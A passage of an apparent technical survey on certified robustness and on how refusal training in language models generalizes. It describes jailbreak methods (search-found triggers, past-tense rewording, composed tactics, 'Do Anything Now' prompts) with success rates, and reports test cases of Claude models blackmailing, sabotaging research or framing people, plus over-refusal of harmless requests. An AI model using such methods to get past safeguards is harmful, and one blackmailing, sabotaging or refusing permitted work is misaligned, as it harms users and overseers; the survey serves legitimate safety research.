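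The ranking among the newer methods is less secure than it appears from the table. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object that researchers usually report one setting per method, although each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched automatically over the settings of four methods, with 300 trials per method on each benchmark, and compared the best trade-offs each could reach. Better tuning raised both clean and certified accuracy, by more than one point for SABR at 2/255 and by about two points for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet. Those gains are larger than most of the differences in certified accuracy between the last three rows of the table.

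Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose their settings using the same test photographs they report results on. When they chose settings on separate photographs, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so published accuracies are probably somewhat too high. At 8/255, all four methods performed about equally well, and plain IBP was among the best when clean accuracy mattered more. They conclude that progress at larger limits has stalled.

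### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

AD-CERT and CC-DIST both use distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. AD-CERT's teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. Write $P_t(x)$ for the probabilities the teacher assigns to the labels of an unaltered photograph, and $P_s(x')$ for those the student assigns to an attacked version. The loss is

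$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x')\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Melis and colleagues show that the first term gives the same training signal as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. When the correct label is the target, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the right and wrong scores becomes. If the teacher instead assigns 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the loss is lowest when the gap is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this gentler target is easier to combine with IBP.

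AD-CERT's advantage over CC-DIST depends on which CC-DIST result we use. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT certified 5.4 points more than CC-DIST when Melis and colleagues trained both themselves, but they used settings chosen for AD-CERT. The advantage is 0.5 points over the published CC-DIST result. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

At 8/255, the teacher had 79.0% clean accuracy and 42.5% under AutoAttack. A student that imitated it only on unaltered photographs, with no IBP term, had 81.3% clean accuracy but 0.5% under AutoAttack. A network trained to match a robust one on ordinary inputs can therefore have far lower worst-case accuracy. A student that imitated the teacher on attacked photographs had 41.6% under AutoAttack.

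### Stronger searches in the same allowed set

No search, however strong, can reduce a network's accuracy below its certified accuracy, as long as it stays within the allowed set. Accuracy under attack gives a limit from the other side. Melis and colleagues measured both limits for AD-CERT and compared them with its adversarially trained teachers:

| Data and limit | Teacher: clean | Teacher: AutoAttack | AD-CERT: clean | AD-CERT: AutoAttack | AD-CERT: certified |
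|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |

In the first row, AD-CERT's true worst-case accuracy lies between 65.1% and 68.4%. The teacher's is at most 72.4%, but we don't know how much lower it might be. For each teacher, the verifier certified none of the first ten photographs within 1,000 seconds apiece. It couldn't finish in that time, which doesn't show that the photographs are vulnerable. Ten photographs are also a small sample. Even if a quarter of a network's photographs were certifiable, there would be about a 6% chance of finding none among ten.

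For the teacher to be less robust than AD-CERT in the first row, a better attack would have to lower its accuracy at least four percentage points below what AutoAttack left, and more than seven to put it below AD-CERT's certified accuracy. A drop that large seems unlikely for standard adversarial training, since AutoAttack is already strong. For someone who wants the most robust network and doesn't need proof, the adversarially trained network looks like the better choice on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. On MNIST, however, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 93.98% and the teacher's accuracy under attack is 93.83%, so AD-CERT is certain to have the better worst case, though only by about 15 images in 10,000.

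Certified training has a clearer advantage when the search used in training is weak. Single-step training can leave a network almost defenseless against iterative attacks. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) combined single-step training with an IBP loss and tuned the combination for accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. Their loss, Exp-IBP, multiplies powers of the adversarial and IBP losses instead of adding them. Exp-IBP prevented this failure in the settings they tested, and in some it matched or beat adversarial training with a five-step search.

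This is probably because the single step relies on the slope of the loss at one point. If the slope changes a lot within the allowed set, the step can miss the worst input. Keeping the intervals small encourages the network to behave almost linearly around each photograph, so the slope remains a good guide to the worst input. De Palma and colleagues also found that training with more attack steps lowers the IBP loss even though it never computes intervals, which suggests that adversarial training and IBP have some of the same effects on the network.

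At large limits on CIFAR-10, plain IBP even beat adversarial training with a ten-step search. Those experiments used shallower networks and longer training, which favor IBP, so they don't show that certified training is generally more robust at large limits. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues found that the adversarially trained teacher was five points ahead under attack.

### Outside the allowed set

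A certificate for per-pixel changes can give little protection against an attacker who makes a different kind of change. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph has a certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per color value. The certificate covers moving every value by the full 8/255, a change with a straight-line length of 1.74, but it doesn't cover moving a single value by 9/255, a change with a length of only 0.035. If the attacker is limited only by straight-line length, the certificate guarantees safety only up to a length of 0.031.

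Converting in the other direction, from length to per-pixel change, also loses most of the protection. Randomized smoothing certifies against changes up to a given Euclidean length, and a certificate for length 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 photograph covers per-pixel changes of up to about 2.3/255. Cullen and colleagues give a general formula for these conversions in their position paper on certification and security, and add that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts.

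Training for certification may still give networks some resistance to other attacks. The comparisons by Melis, Kaulen and De Palma and their colleagues don't test this, because they all use per-pixel changes. The earlier results for adversarial training are a reason for caution, because raising the per-pixel limit too far reduced protection against unfamiliar attacks, and IBP constrains the network even more strongly.

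Cullen and colleagues argue more broadly that certificates do not yet provide security. Certificates are limited in what they cover, and an attacker who can see a certificate's radius can find adversarial examples more easily by not searching within it. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other protections, and they call the possible result security theater.

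Cullen and colleagues' objection that attacked photographs can also receive certificates has a good answer if we know the attacker's limit. Suppose a network certifies a photograph's label for every change of up to 8/255. If the attacker could only make changes up to that size, the original photograph is inside the certified region and must get the same label. The attack therefore didn't change the label, although the network may have been wrong about the original too. They accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker with a known limit. To get a certificate for a new wrong label, an attacker has to go beyond the certified limit, which a real attacker may well be able to do.

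They also consider the objection that incomplete protection is better than none, and that researchers develop certificates for technical users who understand their limits. They answer that less technical people will eventually rely on the same systems and may overestimate them. This concern is reasonable, but it is a prediction about people's behavior, and the paper doesn't measure the effect. It isn't a reason to avoid using certificates as one protection among several, with a clear description of the allowed set.

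Choosing the allowed set to match a realistic attacker can also make certification cheaper. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, consider an attacker who has to choose one change and apply it to every photograph, such as a sticker on a camera lens. The attacker's best result is

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)].$$

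Ordinary adversarial training finds the worst change for each photograph and then averages the losses, whereas this objective averages the loss over all photographs for each change and then takes the maximum over changes. Suppose one photograph fails only under change A and another only under change B. An attacker who can choose a different change for each photograph makes both fail, but an attacker who must use the same change on both makes only one fail.

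For each photograph, Xu and Singh train the network on small boxes around changes that fool it on other photographs in the same batch, and leave out the change that would be worst for the photograph itself. This constrains the network less, and clean accuracy was up to 10.3 points higher than with standard certified training. In one comparison, their network had 35.62% certified accuracy against universal changes, where the same change is applied to every photograph, and a network adversarially trained against such changes had 1.51%. The extra clean accuracy comes from giving up some protection against attackers who can tailor a change to each photograph.

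### Shrinking a proven volume of unsafe states

Training can also use bounds to make failures rarer when it can't rule them out. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, trained neural networks to steer a simulated rectangular robot through two rooms and a corridor without hitting the walls. Each network first learned to imitate 500 collision-free routes. That made it reliable near those routes, but gave no assurance elsewhere. They then retrained it by repeating these steps 50 times:

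1. Divide the robot's possible positions and orientations into small boxes, or cells, using finer cells where a collision might happen.
2. Use IBP to bound the steering commands the network could give anywhere in each cell.
3. Combine those bounds with the robot's equations of motion to get a box containing every state it could reach in the next step.
4. Add a penalty for the part of that box outside the known safe cells, and adjust the network.

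If the penalty reaches zero, the robot can never leave the safe region. If it doesn't, the remaining overlap gives a proven limit on the size of the unsafe region. This resembles the quantity that Webb and colleagues estimated by sampling.

| Controller | Volume that may be unsafe | Cells that may lead outside | Imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, fine cells | −84.6% | −31.6% | +7.2% |
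| Three hidden layers, coarse cells | −54.4% | −15.3% | +5.6% |
| Two hidden layers, fine cells | −30.9% | −9.5% | +7.4% |

The volume fell much more than the number of cells did. In most of the cells where the robot might have left the safe region before, it still might leave, but not go as far. An attacker who could choose the robot's starting position would still have many candidates to try. The third controller also had the weakest penalty, so its smaller improvement doesn't show that shallower networks are harder to make safe.

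These reductions are in a bound rather than in the number of collisions, so retraining may have made the robot safer, made the intervals tighter, or both. The measured volume is also of states the robot could reach in the next step. Vlantis and colleagues treat it as a limit on the volume of dangerous starting states, but the two volumes can differ if the controller maps many starting states into a smaller space.

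Even so, training on the bound is a stronger version of the volume objective than training on random samples, because the bound covers even pockets of unsafe states too small for sampling to find. The method is practical here because the robot's state consists of only three numbers. With ten cells along each dimension, the robot's state space needs 1,000 cells, but the space of CIFAR-10 images would need $10^{3072}$.

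### Certificates for language and sequence models

Bounds are harder to compute for text models because the input can be very long and because transformers, the usual architecture for language models, contain operations that are hard to bound. Some alternatives to transformers, such as Mamba, read a text one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size. Xie and Alanwar (2026) found in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* that IBP can work on some of these models for text of any length.

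In a simple case, each number $h$ in the memory changes by the rule $h' = ah + u$, where $a$ is between 0 and 1 and $u$ comes from the new token. If $a$ is fixed and the uncertainty in $u$ has radius $r_u$, each step changes the radius $r$ of the uncertainty in $h$ to $ar + r_u$. Starting from 0, $r$ never exceeds $r_u/(1-a)$, no matter how many tokens the model reads.

Intervals fail when the update mixes numbers with opposite signs. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two memory values, where each step rotates the memory and shrinks it by 15%. The true effect of input changes of size $\epsilon$ never exceeds about $4.7\epsilon$. But a rotated box needs a larger upright box around it, so the intervals grow by 20% per step. After 100 steps, their radius is about 200 million times $\epsilon$.

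They also found that training can reduce the robust loss without making the model robust on longer texts. In Mamba and a related model called minGRU, a number in the model's state that decays slowly also changes slowly in response to new input. Suppose the uncertainty in one such number would eventually reach 1 but grows by only about a millionth per token. After 512 tokens it is still about 0.0005, so training on texts of that length barely penalizes it. In an initial study, models trained this way lost their certificates for texts of unlimited length. They fixed this by training on a bound that covers every length.

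With this remedy and a limit on how long the memory lasts, small minGRU models classified 83.7% of film reviews correctly as positive or negative. For 72.2% of reviews, the certificate covered replacing words with close synonyms, even when any number of copies of a fixed passage came before the review. Mamba did less well, with accuracy on unaltered reviews below 78% in two of three training runs. The certificates also come with weaker memory. When 4,096 neutral tokens followed a review, these models retained no detectable information about it.

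The protection is also narrow. When Xie and Alanwar allowed any sequence made from eight different tokens before a review, they could certify none of the reviews. Their models have only two layers and no pretraining, and an attacker writing to a chat model can use far more than eight different tokens.

Transformers are harder to certify because they use softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and layer normalization, which rescales numbers to a standard range. Both involve division, so exact methods for networks made of linear layers and ReLUs don't apply. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) instead uses approximate bounds to certify the effects of editing a transformer to remove or preserve a skill. These bounds give a lower limit on the safe radius, and an attack gives an upper limit. The approximate bounds matched the exact answer on a small ReLU network, but there is no exact answer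 to compare them with for the transformer.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends bounds to pretrained models at the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are very small by current standards. It certifies findings about how a model's internal parts behave across a set of similar inputs. On BERT-tiny, a certificate for changes of up to 0.002 in every direction couldn't distinguish two attention heads (the parts that combine information from different words), but a certificate for a set shaped to fit actual paraphrases could. So for text, the shape of the allowed set may matter as much as its size.

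For large language models, it is more practical to certify that failures are rare than to certify the worst case. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies that a model will answer correctly on all but a stated fraction of randomly altered versions of a prompt. In one test that fraction was 10%, and accuracy on altered versions of certified prompts was close to 100%. Unmodified models could be certified on only a limited share of the examples, but a correction for bias raised that share substantially. Because the certificate allows up to 10% of the altered prompts to fail, an attacker can still search for one that does.

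## What does refusal training minimize, and how far does it reach beyond its examples?

Refusal training minimizes an average loss over a collection of prompts, so its objective does not directly limit what a language model does on other prompts. Trained models refuse many requests they have never seen, but simple rewordings have often gotten them to comply. Training on a much wider collection of known tricks protects well against new combinations of those tricks, but less well against attacks from other sources. It can also make a model refuse harmless requests, unless developers include many harmless prompts that look like attacks.

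### What the losses average over

In the simplest version, developers collect harmful requests, write a refusal for each and fine-tune the model to reproduce it. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y^+$ be the refusal. The supervised loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+) \sim D_{\text{harm}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{ok}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

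The first term trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The second is computed on ordinary conversations and keeps the model from refusing everything. Developers can also make a harmful answer $y^-$ less likely by adding the average of $-\log(1-\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x))$ over the harmful requests.

A model can have a low average loss and still fail almost every time on one prompt. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful prompts, each with a single possible refusal. One model refuses every prompt with probability 99%, which gives an average loss of 0.010. Another refuses 999 of them with probability 99.9% and the last with probability 1%, which gives an average loss of 0.0056. Minimizing average loss therefore favors the second model, even though it will almost certainly fail on the last prompt.

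Preference training uses comparisons between replies. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example pairs a better reply with a worse one, and the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-) \sim D}\left[-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparisons count, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a grader, often trained on people's preferences, gives each a reward $r$:

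$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)].$$

All of these objectives average over prompts, and none contains a maximum. A prompt outside the collection gets no direct training signal. Reinforcement learning also gives no signal about replies the model never samples, which usually include the rarest harmful ones.

The supervised loss also doesn't cover replies that have already begun to comply. The loss on a refusal is a sum over its tokens, and each token is predicted from the prompt and the refusal so far. Preference training covers this case because its examples include the harmful answers.

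OpenAI has made the reward less binary. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method it used for GPT-5. They argue that refusal training is brittle because it teaches a model to judge the user's intent. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly. The new reward judges the output instead:

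$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The helpfulness score $h$ and the safety score $s$ both run from 0 to 1. A severe violation scores $s = 0$, and a mild one scores between 0 and 1. The model can also earn helpfulness by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

This is still an average, and it doesn't make safety a strict limit. A full answer with $h = 1$ and a mild violation that brings $s$ down to 0.8 gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe answer with $h = 0.7$. Since no reward is lower than zero, a model that commits a severe violation in 1% of otherwise good replies loses only 1% of its reward, however much harm the violation could do.

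Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model trained with the new reward was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the other model on harmless and malicious ones. Human reviewers rated a third fewer of its replies clearly unsafe. The comparison measured safety on the kind of request users already send and didn't include a search for new attacks.

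Laboratories also measure such averages before a release. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations representative of recent traffic, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and estimated how often it produced disallowed content. The result is a probability of failure for that one distribution of conversations. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported results on prompts chosen because existing models handled them poorly, and warned that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

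### Refusing plain requests and resisting a search

A model can refuse nearly every plain harmful request and still give in quickly to an attacker. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) studied triggers, which are strings of mostly meaningless text that an automated search finds and adds to a request. For a set of 25 harmful requests, they measured how many percentage points a trigger added to the share that a model answered. The table combines their results with the rates on plain requests, averaged over five test sets, from the paper's 2024 version.

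| Model | Safety training | Harmful replies to plain requests | Added by triggers after 100 search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Preference training | 0.0% | 0 points |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference training | 1.0% | 0 points |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Fine-tuning on Llama2-7B-Chat's replies | 0.2% | 40 or more |
| Saferpaca-7B | Fine-tuning with 2,000 safety examples | 2.1% | 40 or more |
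| SelfAlign-7B | Fine-tuning on replies written under guidelines | 4.8% | 40 or more |
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuning on a larger model's replies | 12.0% | 40 or more |

The clearest case is DistilLlama2-7B, which learned to refuse by copying Llama2-7B-Chat. It is almost as safe as its teacher on plain requests but lacks its teacher's resistance to triggers. The image classifier that copied a robust teacher only on unaltered photographs failed in the same way.

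Triggers found on fine-tuned models also worked on requests that the search hadn't used, including some on quite different topics, such as hate speech. An attacker can therefore run the search once and reuse the result.

It remains unproven that the preference objective itself makes models more robust than supervised fine-tuning does. The gap in the supervised loss could give preference training an advantage, since these searches try to make a model begin its reply by agreeing. But most of the models in the table differ in much more than their objective, and Meade and colleagues note that several of the preference-trained models had also undergone extensive testing by people trying to break them. In their one controlled comparison, they trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data with each method, and triggers broke both versions equally fast. They may be right to suspect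 that the model was too small or had too little data for DPO to work well.

The zeros also depend on the search. Meade and colleagues stopped each full search after 24 hours, and some searches on preference-trained models never found a trigger that worked on any request. They don't claim that no such trigger exists.

### A change of tense

Preference-trained models have failed on much simpler changes. In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They made up to 20 attempts per request and counted the request as answered if any attempt succeeded. An automated judge, GPT-4, gave these results:

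| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

The 20 attempts account for only part of the increase, because a single attempt already succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. With Llama-3 70B, a stricter judge, the rate for GPT-4o after 20 attempts was 65%.

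Under this stricter judge, triggers found by search on Vicuna worked on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. A developer who tested only those triggers would have thought the model very robust. With GPT-4 as the judge, R2D2, a model trained against triggers found by search, answered 98% of the requests when they were rephrased in the past tense.

Refusals do carry over to some changes in how a request is worded. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier work in which safety training generalized to other languages. Translating a request changes every word, while changing its tense alters only a few words but can still get past refusals, so the amount of changed text is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

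They also showed that this gap is easy to close once developers know about it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, then tested it on the other 50. They mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation to limit over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), which they measured on 100 borderline requests about the same topics.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless borderline requests refused |
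|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked for new requests in the same tense, so it generalized within one kind of attack, but it required knowing about that attack first.

### A wider collection of tricks

One reply is that developers just need a broader training distribution. No training set can contain every disguise for a harmful request, but most disguises may combine a limited number of tricks. If so, a model trained on many combinations might recognize new ones.

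*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) tested a version of this idea with tricks that ordinary users had invented. Researchers built the collection in these steps:

1. They searched two public logs of chatbot conversations for prompts that a moderation filter had flagged, and kept about 16,850 that drew a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model.
2. They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then looked for these and any new tactics in all the prompts. It found about 105,000 examples, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters.
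3. Language models rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics, and filters removed results that had lost the original intent.
4. The researchers disguised harmless requests in the same way, so that the collection also included prompts that look like attacks but aren't.

The collection has 262,000 prompts with replies. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples plus 200,000 from the collection, split equally among plain harmful, plain harmless, disguised harmful and disguised harmless prompts. They also trained versions without some of these groups.

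| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | New disguised requests answered | Attacks from another source that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
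| All four groups | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain prompts almost eliminated harmful answers to plain requests but did little for disguised ones. Training only on disguised prompts left a fifth of plain harmful requests answered, so training on harder cases doesn't automatically prevent harmful answers to easier ones.

With all four groups, the success rate of new disguised requests fell by a factor of about 42. There are around $4 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose seven tactics from 5,688, so the model can have seen almost none of these combinations. It evidently learned something that carries over to new combinations.

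Attacks from another source, the well-known "Do Anything Now" prompts that users wrote and shared, fell by a factor of only 4.7. Even this figure may be optimistic for a novel attack, because the chat logs that supplied the training data probably contained many of the same tactics. The researchers didn't hold out whole clusters of tactics or separate older tactics from newer ones, so their experiment is good evidence for generalization to new combinations of known tactics but much weaker evidence for generalization to new tactics.

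The harmless prompts prevented over-refusal and also made the model more resistant to attacks from the other source. Without them, the model refused 54.4% of disguised harmless requests, and attacks from the other source succeeded 36.7% of the time instead of 14.0%. The model had probably learned to refuse the style of the disguised prompts, so it refused harmless prompts in that style and missed harmful ones written in another. When harmful and harmless prompts share a style, the model has to rely more on the request itself to tell them apart. Consistent with this explanation, the model trained only on harmful prompts refused 10.0% of plain harmless requests that sounded dangerous, close to the 8.4% refused by the model with no safety data.

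Adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones helped considerably, but the model needed up to 60,000 safety examples to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts correctly on average.

Newer methods use paired prompts to teach a model to ignore disguises. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, because rewording a request changes the model's reply even though the intent is the same. Its method trains a model to answer the disguised version of a request with the refusal it would give to the plain one. The model is trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 100 different ones disguised in the same format, so the test covers new requests but not new kinds of attack.

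Training without harmful requests can also help. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) reports that training on trick questions, which are designed to catch careless reasoning, made models more resistant to jailbreaks in most settings. It also made later safety fine-tuning more effective, though models then refused more harmless requests. According to the paper's theory, the benefit depends on how much the surface changes in the training questions overlap with those in the attacks. If that is right, this training will do little against an attack that changes a prompt in a wholly unfamiliar way.

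### Training models to reason about the rules

Laboratories have tried to extend the reach of each example by teaching models the rules behind a refusal. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that earlier methods force a model to work out the rules from labeled examples, and to answer without time to think. The method it introduced for the company's o-series models works as follows:

1. Give a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant safety rules, and record its reasoning and its answer.
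2. Use a grader that can see the rules to filter out bad examples.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts, and fine-tune the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without them.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same grader to supply the reward.

The objective is still an average over prompts, but each example now teaches the model a rule and how to apply it. For instance, a rule against helping people evade the police covers requests in any language, code or tense, as long as the model recognizes what the user wants. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalized strongly to unfamiliar situations.

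Past-tense rewording still worked on early o1 models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the attack success rate from 2% to 78% on o1-preview and from 3% to 84% on o1-mini, as judged by GPT-4. Both rates were 50% under a stricter judge, and many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much. In the reasoning summaries from successful attacks, the model often acknowledged that the request might be harmful, but it answered anyway because it wrongly decided that the rule didn't apply to a question about history.

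The best evidence that reasons improve generalization concerns a model's own conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude, acting on its own, would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

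The researchers got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of quite different examples, compared with 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios. In the new examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude itself has no chance to misbehave. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the replies. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have), the rate was 19%.

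Training close to a test can make the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak.

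They think Claude 4's failures came mostly from gaps in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Adding descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to chats with harmful requests made its conduct in the agent tests improve somewhat faster, even though the model never needed the tools in those chats. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), which trained weaker models to reason about safety with the help of stronger ones, likewise attributes unsafe behavior to the base model.

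In another Anthropic experiment from 2026, researchers taught models different specifications of values and then trained them on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model extended the preferences according to its own specification, even to unrelated areas such as art and transportation. The same examples can therefore lead to different behavior outside the training set, depending on how the model interprets them.

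These experiments on reasons support the claim that reasons make good behavior more common in unfamiliar situations, which is a gain in average behavior over a wider range of situations. None of them includes an attacker who searches for a prompt that defeats the reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in its own tests of how alignment generalizes does not establish reliability across settings.

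### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has a failure probability of zero and doesn't fail in the worst case either. Both objectives therefore need an added reward for useful answers, and a comparison of safety methods means little without their over-refusal rates.

Even a small rate of wrong refusals matters because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it correctly refuses 990 and wrongly refuses 19,980, so about 95% of its refusals are mistakes. The studies above measured refusal rates on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the rates would be much lower across all traffic. But people who send borderline requests often have good reasons for asking, such as studying a disease or securing a computer network.

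The trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests can vary with the model and the rules used in training. With 2% refusals in the training data, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 24% of past-tense attacks and refused 6% of borderline harmless requests, compared with 27% and 19% for Llama-3 8B. *STAR-S* (2026) trains a model on its own reasoning about safety rules. Removing the general rules increased over-refusal and had little effect on safety.

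Partial answers further reduce the loss of helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues tested their matched models on 620 prompts related to biological risk, including harmless ones. The model trained with the new reward was as safe as the refusal-trained one, and its safe answers scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness. The new approach also seems to make failures less serious. Of the unsafe replies to these prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole difference.

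An over-refusal rate is an average, so it depends heavily on which requests the test includes. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. A month earlier, it had reported very low rates for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests by the company Vals AI in which Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Both findings can be correct because they cover different requests. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that an older model took over on about 8% of its tasks. Some of the refusals therefore probably come from separate safeguards instead of the model's training, though the result is the same for a biologist.

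## Does training on the worst prompts that can be found carry over to new ones?

Training a language model on the worst prompts that a search can find makes it harder to attack, and some of the protection extends to kinds of attack that weren't used in training. But a model can block one new attack completely and still fail against another most of the time. The result depends heavily on which prompts the search starts from, and models trained this way tend to refuse harmless requests more often.

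### A filter for injuries

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran an early test on unrestricted text, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, and a small classifier had to block the new sentence if it introduced an injury to a character. An injury that got past the classifier stood in for a catastrophe.

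The classifier first learned from 166,210 labeled snippets. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one:

1. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier rated as safe.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the injury score.

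Adversarial snippets replaced ordinary ones, so every version of the classifier trained on the same amount of data. The researchers also blocked any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. This strict threshold blocked around a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

The original and final classifiers each missed two injuries in a test on 100,033 ordinary snippets, 2,447 of which contained an injury. The failure rate was therefore about one in 50,000 before adversarial training, and with so few misses, the test couldn't have detected even a halving of that rate. Ziegler and colleagues credit much of the reliability to the strict threshold.

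Contractors using the rewriting tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. Worst-case training therefore roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but it didn't make failures measurably rarer. The extra time is a modest gain because an attacker can reuse a passage that works.

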